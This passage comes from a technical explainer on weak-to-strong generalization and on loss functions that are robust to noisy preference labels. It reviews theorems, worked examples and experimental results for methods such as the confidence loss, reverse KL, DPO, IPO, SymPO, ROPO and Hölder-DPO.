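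The same mechanism also preserves the student's mistakes. If the student gives a correct answer a probability of 0.2 and the supervisor gives it 0.9, the mixed label is 0.225, so the example barely corrects the student. When α is at least 0.5 and the threshold is near one half, the mixed label always favours the answer the student already prefers. The weak labels therefore influence the student most early in training, while α is still small.

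With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer errors. With this loss, stopping training at the ideal moment rather than when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaked added only about 5 points when the gap between the models was large.

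The loss was slightly worse than cross-entropy for smaller students, and on some datasets it had little effect or hurt performance. Its moving threshold requires a task with few classes whose frequencies are roughly known, so it cannot be applied directly to written answers. Other methods worked best on the remaining tasks. In chess, the researchers trained a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. In reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, ignoring which one people had preferred, which recovered another 10 to 20 points of the gap.

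The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The confidence loss beat cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect with models of about this size. EleutherAI also tried penalizing uncertain predictions and skipping examples on which the student was already confident, but neither change to the loss was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

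### A guarantee for reverse KL

The confidence loss came from an intuition about what a strong model already knows. For reverse KL, Yao and colleagues proved a guarantee. Under their assumptions, a student trained with reverse KL satisfies

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement.

The error is the forward KL from the true answers to the model's predictions. If each question has one right answer, this is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. The disagreement, or misfit, is the reverse KL between student and supervisor, which training minimises. Mulgund and Pabbaraju independently proved a similar theorem in the same year.

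The theorem makes three assumptions. The predictors available to the student must form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two of them is also available. One of them must give the true answers exactly. Training must find the predictor with the lowest reverse KL on unlimited data. A second theorem drops the last two assumptions and adds error terms, which shrink as the best available predictor improves and as the number of weak labels grows.

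The proof resembles a geometric argument about distances. Suppose a point S lies outside a convex region and P is the point in the region closest to S. For any other point T in the region, the angle at P between the lines to S and T is at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from T to S is at least the sum of the squared distances from T to P and from P to S. In the proof, T is the truth, S is the supervisor, P is the student, and KL divergences replace squared distances.

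The earlier example, in which three questions must all get the same prediction, illustrates the guarantee. These shared predictions form a convex set, which includes the truth if we allow a probability of 1.

| Supervisor's probabilities for the right answer | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Student's error, reverse KL | Student's error, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.806 | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.635 |
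| 0.01, 0.70 and 0.70 | 1.773 | 0.484 | 1.289 | 0.755 |

In both rows, the reverse-KL student's error is lower than its supervisor's by exactly the disagreement. In the second row, the supervisor's top answer is right on two of the three questions, but the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.28 and gets all three wrong. The theorem limits only the average logarithmic loss, which the student reduces by being less confident on the first question, so its accuracy can still fall.

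The guarantee also does not show that reverse KL is better than forward KL. In this example, the forward-KL student beats its supervisor too, and in the second row it does much better than the reverse-KL student.

### The objection from softmax

Xu and colleagues object that classifiers usually break the convexity assumption. A classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two classes is the sigmoid σ. Averaging the probabilities of two such models usually gives probabilities that no single model can produce.

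For example, a logistic model predicts σ(wx), where x is a feature and w is a weight. With w = 0, the prediction is 0.5 everywhere. With w = 4, it is 0.982 at x = 1 and almost 1 at x = 2. The average of the two models is 0.741 at x = 1 and 0.750 at x = 2. But a weight that gives 0.741 at x = 1 gives 0.891 at x = 2, so no model of this form matches the average. The theorem therefore does not normally cover a language model, even when developers train only its last layer.

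Xu and colleagues prove a similar inequality that needs neither convexity nor a predictor that is exactly right. It holds on average over repeated training runs and has an extra term:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement + residual.

The residual is zero if the student's predictions match a suitable average of all the supervisors that could have led to the same student. In that case, the student's gain equals the spread of the supervisors around their average. The student avoids mistakes specific to its supervisor's training sample but keeps those that all the supervisors share. For example, if every small model trained on film reviews misreads sarcasm, their average will too, and so will the student.

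Their experiments on Amazon product reviews fit this account. Training students on the averaged predictions of several supervisors lowered the test loss, mainly by reducing variation between runs. But most of the students' loss came from error that remained after averaging over runs.

Xu and colleagues also prove an inequality with the two directions swapped, using forward KL to measure the disagreement and reverse KL to measure the error, so the theory supports both directions, depending on how one measures error. They consider reverse cross-entropy the more natural training loss because researchers usually evaluate models with forward cross-entropy. Their bounds also improve as the student's predictions become more certain, which may help explain why the confidence loss works.

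### Why a perfect fit leaves no gain

In these inequalities, the disagreement measures how much the student can gain, but training minimises it. A student that reproduces its supervisor exactly gains nothing, whichever f-divergence it minimises, as the earlier limit showed. Yao and colleagues extended that limit to finite data. If the student fits the weak labels perfectly, its error approaches its supervisor's as the number of labels grows.

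Something therefore has to stop the student from fitting the labels perfectly, such as limited flexibility, a short training run or few labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed the last of these in linear regression. Their student had the same features and training rule as its supervisor, and trained to completion with no penalty on its weights. It could still outperform the supervisor if the number of weak labels was within a certain range.

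With m labels, the student's weights can vary in only m directions, so it cannot reproduce everything its supervisor has learned. If the missing directions contain more of the supervisor's error than of the true signal, the student does better than its supervisor. The student therefore needs enough labels to learn the signal, but not so many that it also copies the error. When the student had more features than its supervisor, extra labels helped in some cases and hurt in others, depending on whether labels or features were scarcer.

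These results are for linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) that found a similar pattern. The stronger model's advantage shrank towards zero beyond a certain number of labels from the weaker one.

### Reverse losses in experiments

Yao and colleagues tested the losses on reward modelling with four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They used two datasets, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness (from HH-RLHF), each with 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons. They tested six pairs of supervisor and student on each dataset, for 12 settings in total, with three training runs per setting.

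Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. The settings share models and test data, so these results are not independent. In 2 of the 12, students trained with the reverse losses did worse than their supervisors. The theorem would rule this out if its assumptions held and accuracy followed the logarithmic loss. On the harmlessness data, reverse cross-entropy also beat ordinary cross-entropy when both included the confidence term.

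Xu and colleagues used the same two kinds of comparison and added Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. They tested five losses, including symmetric cross-entropy, which is the weighted sum of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy from earlier work on images. They also tested their own confidence-adaptive loss, which uses reverse cross-entropy for the labels the supervisor is least sure of and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over six pairs of models for each set of comparisons. The last column is for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In that test, AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised a vision transformer.

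| Loss | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.23 | 67.36 | 66.68 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.93 | 68.03 | 54.63 |
| Confidence loss | 95.15 | 67.96 | 68.06 |
| Confidence-adaptive | 95.54 | 68.38 | 70.03 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 95.31 | 68.65 | 68.42 |

Reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs on helpfulness, but for only one of six on harmlessness. On harmlessness, it was nearly level or ahead with GPT-2 students and trailed by 0.5 to 1.1 points with Qwen students. Xu and colleagues think reverse cross-entropy is most useful when the supervisor is unsure and ordinary cross-entropy when it is confident, so they combined the two.

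For every pair, one of the two mixtures came first or tied for first. But the mixtures had an advantage, because their scores and the confidence loss's are the best of four to six settings each, while the two plain losses had only one. Most of the differences are also around a point or less. On 4,000 test comparisons, an accuracy near 68% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, although part of that error cancels when comparing losses because they were all tested on the same comparisons. The largest gain on these comparisons was for Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B on helpfulness, where the confidence-adaptive loss scored 69.20% and cross-entropy 66.03%.

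The helpfulness test uses human choices as its correct answers. If 18% of HH-RLHF's test labels are wrong, as Gemini judged in the earlier check, a perfect model would score about 82%. A student can also raise its score by copying errors that its supervisor learned from human raters.

On ImageNet, reverse cross-entropy scored 12 points below ordinary cross-entropy, and below the 56.6% that Burns and colleagues had measured for AlexNet itself. This is probably because, like MAE, it learns slowly at first when there are many classes. The results on yes-or-no questions are therefore weak evidence about tasks with many possible answers.

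Xu and colleagues also shrank the supervisor's probabilities towards one half without changing which answer it favoured. Models trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even when every label lay between 0.4995 and 0.5005, while the accuracy of those trained with ordinary cross-entropy fell rapidly. This robustness helps only if the supervisor favours the right answer.

### Added flips and the supervisor's own errors

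Yao and colleagues compared six f-divergences on the same GPT-2 tasks. They also flipped the supervisor's probability from w to 1 − w for a random 10% to 50% of the training examples. With no added flips, most divergences did about as well as cross-entropy. Reverse KL and Jeffreys, the sum of both KL directions, tended to do slightly better, and Jensen–Shannon slightly worse. With 10% to 40% added flips, cross-entropy lost much of its accuracy and squared Hellinger did best, sometimes beating the next-best loss by as much as 3 points.

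At a 50% noise rate, the order changed again. On harmlessness, Chi-squared and Jensen–Shannon beat cross-entropy for all six pairs, but every loss scored below 50%. On helpfulness, they beat it for four of the six pairs. Labels carry no information at this noise rate, so these differences are weak evidence of which loss tolerates errors.

The success of squared Hellinger fits earlier results on random noise. When a label names a single class, the divergence is 2(1 − √p), where p is the probability the model gives to the label. This is the same as generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.5. In preliminary experiments on weak labels without added flips, Burns and colleagues found that generalized cross-entropy was no better than ordinary cross-entropy. The two findings are compatible if this kind of loss corrects for random flips but not for the supervisor's own errors.

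Burns and colleagues compared the effects of a supervisor's own errors and random ones, using linear classifiers on fixed features of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. Trained on the supervisor's labels, the student did little better than the supervisor. They then trained it on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, and it did far better than those labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's own. All three versions used an ordinary logistic loss.

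A more extreme test added the supervisor's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with cross-entropy, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but most of its benefit depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to imitate.

Language models learn from human writing and may become very good at predicting what people will say. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting smaller models, so Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about models trained on human feedback.

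### Newer models

By 2026, changing the loss had become a small part of work on weak supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise the newer Qwen3-4B-Base on comparisons of chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including plain training on the weak labels. The best method recovered 23% of the performance gap.

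They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which recovered 97% within five days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of that 97% may come from selecting whatever scored well by chance. However, the best method also beat the earlier ones on mathematics and coding. The agents could change the loss function, but the methods that Wen and colleagues describe mostly change the data instead, by correcting weak labels or choosing which to trust.

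The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, corrects weak labels using the strong model's own preferences between answers. The gain was half a point, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues found that the preferences they had extracted from the base model were too weak to correct many labels, and they suspect that a better way of extracting them would help.

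## Which losses hold up on noisy preference comparisons?

Some mistakes in preference data come from a weaker supervisor's habits, and others are closer to random slips. Changing the loss can help with random slips, and researchers have proposed several replacements for DPO's loss. Nearly all of them depend on a single number for each comparison, the margin m. In DPO, m is the implicit reward of the answer labelled better minus that of the other answer. The losses differ most when m is far below zero, where the model is confident that the label is wrong.

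### How hard a contradicted pair pulls

Let p = σ(m) be the probability the model gives to the label. The gradient weight is the slope of the loss with respect to m with its sign reversed, so a positive weight raises the margin. Since p has slope p(1 − p), the weights follow from the chain rule:

- DPO uses the logistic loss −log p, which has the weight 1 − p.
- IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the squared loss (m − ½)². Its weight is 1 − 2m, which grows without limit as m falls and turns negative once m exceeds one half.
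- SymPO (symmetric preference optimization), proposed by Nishimori and colleagues, uses a symmetric loss. With the sigmoid loss 1 − p, the weight is p(1 − p). The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at m = −1 to 0 at m = 1, so its weight is ½ between those points and zero outside them.
- ROPO (robust preference optimization) adds the logistic and sigmoid losses, with α times as much of the sigmoid. Up to a constant factor, its weight is (1 − p)(1 + αp). Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, chose α = 14.
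- Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), averages over a batch of pairs before taking the logarithm. The loss is −β′ log(average of p^(1/β′)), and a pair's weight is p^(1/β′)(1 − p) divided by that average.
- Hölder-DPO, the method of Fujisawa and colleagues, uses −(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ) for each pair. Its weight is γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)².

The overall scale of a loss matters little, because developers can offset it with the learning rate. The table therefore gives each weight as a multiple of the same loss's weight at m = 0. It uses α = 14, β′ = 1 and γ = 2.

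| Loss | m = −8 | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| IPO | 17 | 9 | 5 | −3 |
| ROPO | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Sigmoid | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.000002 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for Dr. DPO and the sigmoid loss agree because taking a logarithm does not move a minimum. Over a whole dataset, Dr. DPO therefore has the same solution as generalized cross-entropy with q = 1/β′, which is the sigmoid loss when β′ = 1. In practice the two differ slightly because Dr. DPO divides by a different average in each batch.

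Mean absolute error learned slowly on images with many classes because most examples started in the flat part of the loss curve. Preference training avoids this problem. When DPO begins, the model is identical to its reference model, so every pair has a margin of zero, where the weight each bounded loss in the table gives a pair is at or near its maximum.

### Which losses are redescending?

Fujisawa and colleagues argue that a robust loss should be redescending, meaning that a pair's influence falls to zero as the model becomes surer that the pair is mislabeled. They measure influence with the influence function from classical statistics, which gives the change in the trained parameters when a small share of flipped pairs is mixed into clean data. For these losses, that change is proportional to the average gradient on the flipped pairs. If the gradients of the model's log-probabilities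 are bounded, the influence goes to zero as m goes to minus infinity whenever the gradient weight does.

They state that no earlier alignment method has this property, citing DPO, IPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO as examples. The claim holds for the first four, since DPO's weight approaches 1, IPO's grows without limit, and the weights of conservative and robust DPO approach positive constants.

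Fujisawa and colleagues report that Dr. DPO's influence approaches a non-zero constant, as DPO's does, but this is wrong. The objective they print for Dr. DPO gives a weight with the factor p^(1/β′), which goes to zero as p does. The denominator does not cancel this factor because it is an average over pairs that are mostly uncontroversial. Dr. DPO does behave like DPO in two situations. If a batch contains only one pair, the power and the logarithm cancel and the loss is exactly −log p. If β′ is large, the weight falls so slowly that it can look constant over a realistic range of margins. At β′ = 10 and m = −4, a pair still has 67% of its weight under DPO, before dividing by the batch average.

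Their list also leaves out the sigmoid loss, a redescending loss that Liang and colleagues had already used in 2024 as the main component of ROPO. The full ROPO loss is not redescending, because its logistic part keeps the weight of a contradicted pair at about a quarter of the maximum.

Hölder-DPO is redescending, as claimed, and its weight falls faster than the sigmoid's. But at its default setting, γ = 2, it is closer to the older methods than its derivation from a divergence suggests. The loss for a pair is then −3p² + 2p³. Adding the loss for the opposite label, with 1 − p in place of p, gives −1 for every p. The loss is therefore symmetric, and all known results about symmetric losses apply to it, including those on what such losses fail to learn.

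A symmetric loss has the same weight at m and −m. A correctly labelled pair at m = 4 therefore pushes the margin up as hard as a flipped copy, at m = −4, pushes it down. Since correct copies are more numerous, the net push is upward at every margin. Under DPO, the flipped copy pushes 55 times as hard as the correct one. If 20% of the copies are flipped, DPO's upward and downward pushes balance at m = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the margin stops there.

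### What noise does to the size of a reward

In the earlier example, where 90% of people prefer an answer and raters flip 20% of the labels, DPO learns a preference of 0.74, and the margin shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. The margin does not shrink by the same factor for every pair:

| True preference | Margin, clean labels | Margin, 20% flipped | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
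| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Margins shrink most for strong preferences, because no margin can exceed 1.39 at this noise rate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* reports that after 10% or 30% of the pairs were swapped, a model trained with DPO moved away from its reference model more slowly and performed worse. Lowering β, which makes the model move further for a given margin, did not restore performance. The uneven shrinkage may explain these results. Halving β would roughly correct the shrinkage for pairs with a 0.90 preference, but it would overshoot on pairs with weaker preferences and fall short on those with stronger ones.

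The other losses have different best margins. The table shows them for the pair with a true preference of 0.90.

| Loss | Clean labels | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| IPO | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 4.79 | 3.32 |
| Ramp | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| Sigmoid, Dr. DPO (β′ = 1), Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) | No limit | No limit |

IPO's optimal margin is proportional to the preference probability minus one half, and random label flips at rate ε multiply that margin by 1 − 2ε whatever the preference. A developer who knew the noise rate could undo the shrinkage by multiplying β by the same factor. Uniform noise therefore distorts IPO's solution more simply than it does that of any other loss here, provided there is enough data for the flips to average out, although a single contradicted pair can still produce a very large gradient.

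The losses in the last two rows have the same best solution with and without noise, but that solution doesn't reflect how strong a preference is. The sigmoid loss pushes a 55% preference towards the same unlimited margin as a 99% one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, 55% of people prefer the first, and β is 0.1. DPO's best solution chooses the first answer 88% of the time, while the sigmoid loss's best solution always chooses it. In practice, the margin's size under such a loss depends mostly on when training stops.

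Choosing a robust loss also means deciding whose opinion counts. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of robustness treats the majority view as the truth and minority views as noise. They consider this reasonable for reducing toxicity but harmful in discussions of opinion. Liang and colleagues kept a small amount of the logistic loss in ROPO partly because its softer preferences might avoid discrimination against minorities.

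### Is the right order enough?

Nishimori and colleagues defend symmetric losses by arguing that preference training needs only the order of the rewards. Their argument has three steps:

1. With unlimited data, any loss whose best score favours the majority label puts each pair in the right order, if some reward function can be best for all pairs at once. The usual symmetric losses favour the majority label in this way.
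2. A symmetric loss has the same best solution under uniform noise below one half, so the order survives the noise.
3. A reward with the right order makes the trained model better on average than its reference model.

The third step uses the fact that the gain in average true reward equals the covariance, under the reference model, between an answer's true reward and π/π_ref, the factor by which training changed its probability. If better answers always have a larger factor, the covariance, and therefore the gain, is positive. The theorem assumes that every pair of answers has some chance of being compared, that the reference model can produce every answer, and that at least two answers differ in quality.

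Random flips can make ordinary DPO rank answers wrongly, even though they do not change which answer wins most comparisons. DPO fits one reward per answer, and flips shrink large reward differences proportionally more than small ones, so adding up the shrunken differences can give the wrong order. Suppose answers A, B, Y and Z have true rewards of 5, 4.8, 2.4 and 0. Raters compare A with Z, B with Y, and Y with Z, and see the other pairs so rarely that they hardly affect the fit. With 20% flips, the difference of 5 between A and Z shrinks to 1.36, while the two differences of 2.4 shrink to 1.10 each. DPO then places A at 1.36 above Z and B at 2.20 above Z, so it ranks B over A. With clean labels, it would rank A over B. IPO ranks B over A even with clean labels, because its best margins are 0.49 for the difference of 5 and 0.42 for each difference of 2.4.

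A symmetric loss reaches its lowest risk only when every pair is in the right order, including pairs that raters seldom compare. This is a theoretical advantage over DPO, but it depends on unlimited data, since a finite dataset may not include the comparison between A and B. Nishimori and colleagues note that their guarantee does not fully extend to finite samples. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2026) analyse a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. They find that the decline in performance on new comparisons as the noise rate rises depends on the number of samples and on how the preferences are distributed.

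The theorem's conclusion is also modest, since beating the reference model is a low bar. Developers need only the order of the reward scores if they generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. In at least three other cases, they also need the sizes of the scores.

The size of a reward difference matters in ordinary RLHF because it determines how far the policy moves from its reference model. It also matters when developers add rewards together. Suppose the more helpful of two answers has a true advantage of 2.20 in helpfulness and a penalty of 1.50 for safety, and the safety labels are accurate. Its total is 0.70 higher than the other answer's. If noise shrinks the helpfulness advantage to 1.05, its total is 0.45 lower, even though both rewards still rank the answers correctly.

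The sizes of the rewards also matter when the model cannot tell which outcome it will get. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −3. On questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, guessing has an average reward of −0.6, so the model should say "I don't know". Learned rewards of 1, 0 and −0.2 put the outcomes in the same order but give guessing an average of +0.52, so the model would do better to guess. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that training can set the probability of every answer separately.

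Nishimori and colleagues state that symmetric losses cannot recover the size of a reward. A developer who needs reward sizes has to use a loss such as the logistic loss, whose best solution gives the underlying probability, and correct it for the noise rate.

### From one-sided errors to uniform ones

SymPO's guarantee is supposed to cover raters who err more in one direction, because randomly swapping the two answers turns unequal error rates into a single average rate. Nishimori and colleagues are thinking of the annotator mentioned earlier, who always favours one model, such as GPT-4, over an older one.

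The step works even if raters favour a position on the screen, as long as the answers appear in random order. Suppose 40% of raters prefer answer A, and raters who prefer the second-listed answer mark the first one 40% of the time. A gets 64% of the labels when listed first and 24% when listed second. The average is 44%, so the labels still favour B.

Now suppose GPT-4's answer is always listed first and is recognisable by its style. On a question where 40% of people truly prefer it, it gets 64% of the labels. Swapping the answers afterwards does not help, because the same text is still labelled as the better one. A model that can detect the style will learn to prefer GPT-4's answer, and a symmetric loss will push its predicted probability for that answer towards 1.

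The proof does not cover this case because it averages the error rate over all pairs, then applies a result that requires the same rate for each pair. If GPT-4's answer is better in 70% of the comparisons, the average error rate is only 12%. Uniform noise at that rate would have left GPT-4's share of the labels at 42% on the example question. The annotator who always prefers GPT-4 is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires both error rates to be below one half, but this annotator is wrong every time the older model's answer is better.

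In the journal version of *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that asymmetric noise "can be effectively treated as symmetric noise", which is more careful than the preprint's claim that the two are equivalent. This fairly describes a bias towards one position. But a preference for a recognisable author or style is a consistent error, and no symmetric loss removes it.

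### Tests of symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues first tested SymPO on pairs of handwritten digits. A network learned a reward for each image from 10,000 comparisons, in which the larger digit was supposed to win. The table gives the percentage of new pairs that the network ranked correctly.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
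| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses performed best even without added flips, perhaps because the original labels already contained errors. The researchers drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model with the digits as rewards, so a 2 loses to a 1 in 27% of comparisons, and about 9% of all labels were wrong. The network also went through the data 100 times, which gave it ample opportunity to memorise individual labels. The logistic loss therefore probably collapsed more because of overfitting than because of the shift in its best solution, which would have left most pairs in the right order.

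The differences were much smaller for a language model that saw each comparison once. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and, separately, from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers, and the table gives the win rates in percent.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
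|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO, loss only | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

On HH-RLHF, DPO dropped only 4.9 points and the sigmoid loss 3.7 when 40% of the labels were flipped. At that noise level, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback, but more than half of that lead was already present without added flips. The lead without added flips may still come from robustness, since the original datasets contain errors, or it may reflect some other effect of the loss, since all methods used the same β and learning rate without separate tuning. The researchers sampled answers ten times from each model but did not repeat training, so their significance tests do not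 reflect variation between training runs.

Robust DPO barely differed from DPO, even though it was given the true noise rate, which is puzzling because its correction is large at 40% noise. The experiment may have used the formula printed in the preprint's appendix, which adds the loss for the opposite label where robust DPO subtracts it. In that case, the baseline was really a rescaled version of conservative DPO. But the wrong sign may only be a misprint. The formula printed for conservative DPO is also wrong, and the experiment can't have used it, because it would have reversed every label at zero noise, which the results rule out. Liang and colleagues, who also had no stake in robust DPO, found it ahead of DPO in all six of their settings with 40% flips, by 0.5 to 10.8 points.

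The journal version claims only "competitive or higher performance" compared with other robust methods when noise is high, which is consistent with the results in the table. ROPO's loss, which is mostly a sigmoid, did about as well as the pure sigmoid loss on HH-RLHF.

Liang and colleagues had tested ROPO as a larger package. After each round of training, it drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and replaces some of them with comparisons against newly generated answers. On a summarisation dataset with 40% flips, ROPO won 75.8% of comparisons with Mistral-7B, and DPO won 49.6%. But it also led by 16 points without added flips, so much of the gain has little to do with artificial noise. They separated the components on UltraFeedback:

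| Method (Mistral-7B) | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new answers | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The paper calls filtering the most effective part of its method, but at 40% noise the loss alone added 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7. Without added noise, the loss alone did slightly worse than DPO, though the DPO figure came from Zephyr, a published model, rather than from the paper's own training run.

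Filtering also depends on the loss, because it uses each pair's loss to judge whether the label is wrong. When the model is only moderately sure of the true preferences, the logistic loss gives clean and flipped pairs similar values. Liang and colleagues calculate that for a clean pair and a flipped pair whose true preferences are both 60%, with a noise rate of 30%, DPO's loss reliably separates the two only when the model's probabilities are within four percentage points of their final values. The sigmoid loss tolerates an error of up to 50 points, since its final values are 0 and 1. In their experiment, about 34% of the pairs with the highest DPO loss were flipped, compared with 60% of those with the highest ROPO loss.

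### Tests of Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues compared Hölder-DPO with DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO, training all the models themselves. They flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual collection of conversations, and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The win rates are in percent.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
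| Robust DPO | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

The two losses whose weights fall to zero came first and second. This supports the idea that a redescending weight helps against random flips, although the paper classifies Dr. DPO as lacking one. Hölder-DPO also did best with smaller models on film reviews and on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF. The film reviews suited it particularly well because the researchers had removed pairs of nearly equal quality, so few correct labels looked like mistakes.

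In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on γ. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the average reward was 0.898 with γ = 1 and between 0.942 and 0.956 with the larger values tested. The share of suspected labels that were actually flipped (the precision of error detection) rose from 64% with γ = 1 to 93% with γ = 2, but was only 79% with γ = 8.

Hölder-DPO may be most useful for cleaning data. Fujisawa and colleagues trained a model with it on the original HH-RLHF and removed the roughly 25% of pairs that were least plausible under that model. Training with ordinary DPO on the cleaned data then worked better than training with Hölder-DPO on the original data. In many of the removed pairs, both answers gave information that a chatbot should refuse to provide, so neither was clearly the right choice.

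### Methods that use more than the margin

Recent proposals use signs of a wrong label other than the size of the margin. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces GAPO (geometric anchor preference optimization). For every batch, GAPO finds the small change in the model's parameters that would lower the average margin most, measures how far each pair's margin would fall, and gives less weight to pairs whose margins would fall further. The reasoning is that a margin that collapses after such a small change may rest on a wrong label, a bias towards length or some other spurious pattern.

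Cho and colleagues compared GAPO with other methods by training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 20% random flips and measuring the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instructions. GAPO scored 27.8%, Dr. DPO 27.4%, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, 25.1%. GAPO's lead over Dr. DPO is smaller than the standard deviation between GAPO's own runs on clean data, which was 0.7 points. Without the flips, GAPO scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%. The noise therefore lowered GAPO's score by about eight points and SimPO's by seven, so GAPO was better than SimPO at both noise levels but no less sensitive to the noise.

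Another of their tests exposes a weakness of redescending losses. They flipped labels in HH-RLHF according to answer length, so that the data favoured shorter answers, and trained Pythia-2.8B on the result. Once 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO did worse than DPO, while GAPO remained the best method. This may be because a redescending loss gives less gradient weight to pairs that contradict the model's current predictions. If the model has learned the false rule about length, those are the correctly labelled pairs that could have corrected it.

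In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that one weight for a whole pair is too coarse, since a bad answer may contain good sentences and a good one may contain mistakes. They derive an ideal weight for each token, which falls as the chance of a wrong label or the size of the token's gradient rises. Because both quantities take a lot of computation, they approximate the weight by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the two answers. They report consistent gains on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm over methods that weight whole answers, again with baselines they ran themselves. One weakness is that the method matches tokens by position, so it compares the tenth token of one answer with the tenth of the other, even if the two are unrelated.

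Several votes on the same pair are more informative than any of these signals. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) takes the share q of votes for an answer and trains against the least favourable share within a range around q. If the model already leans towards the majority answer, its target drops from q to q − √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the width of the range. With ρ = 0.1, a 70% majority becomes a target of 56%. A 60% majority would become a target below 50%, so the model learns no preference between the two answers.

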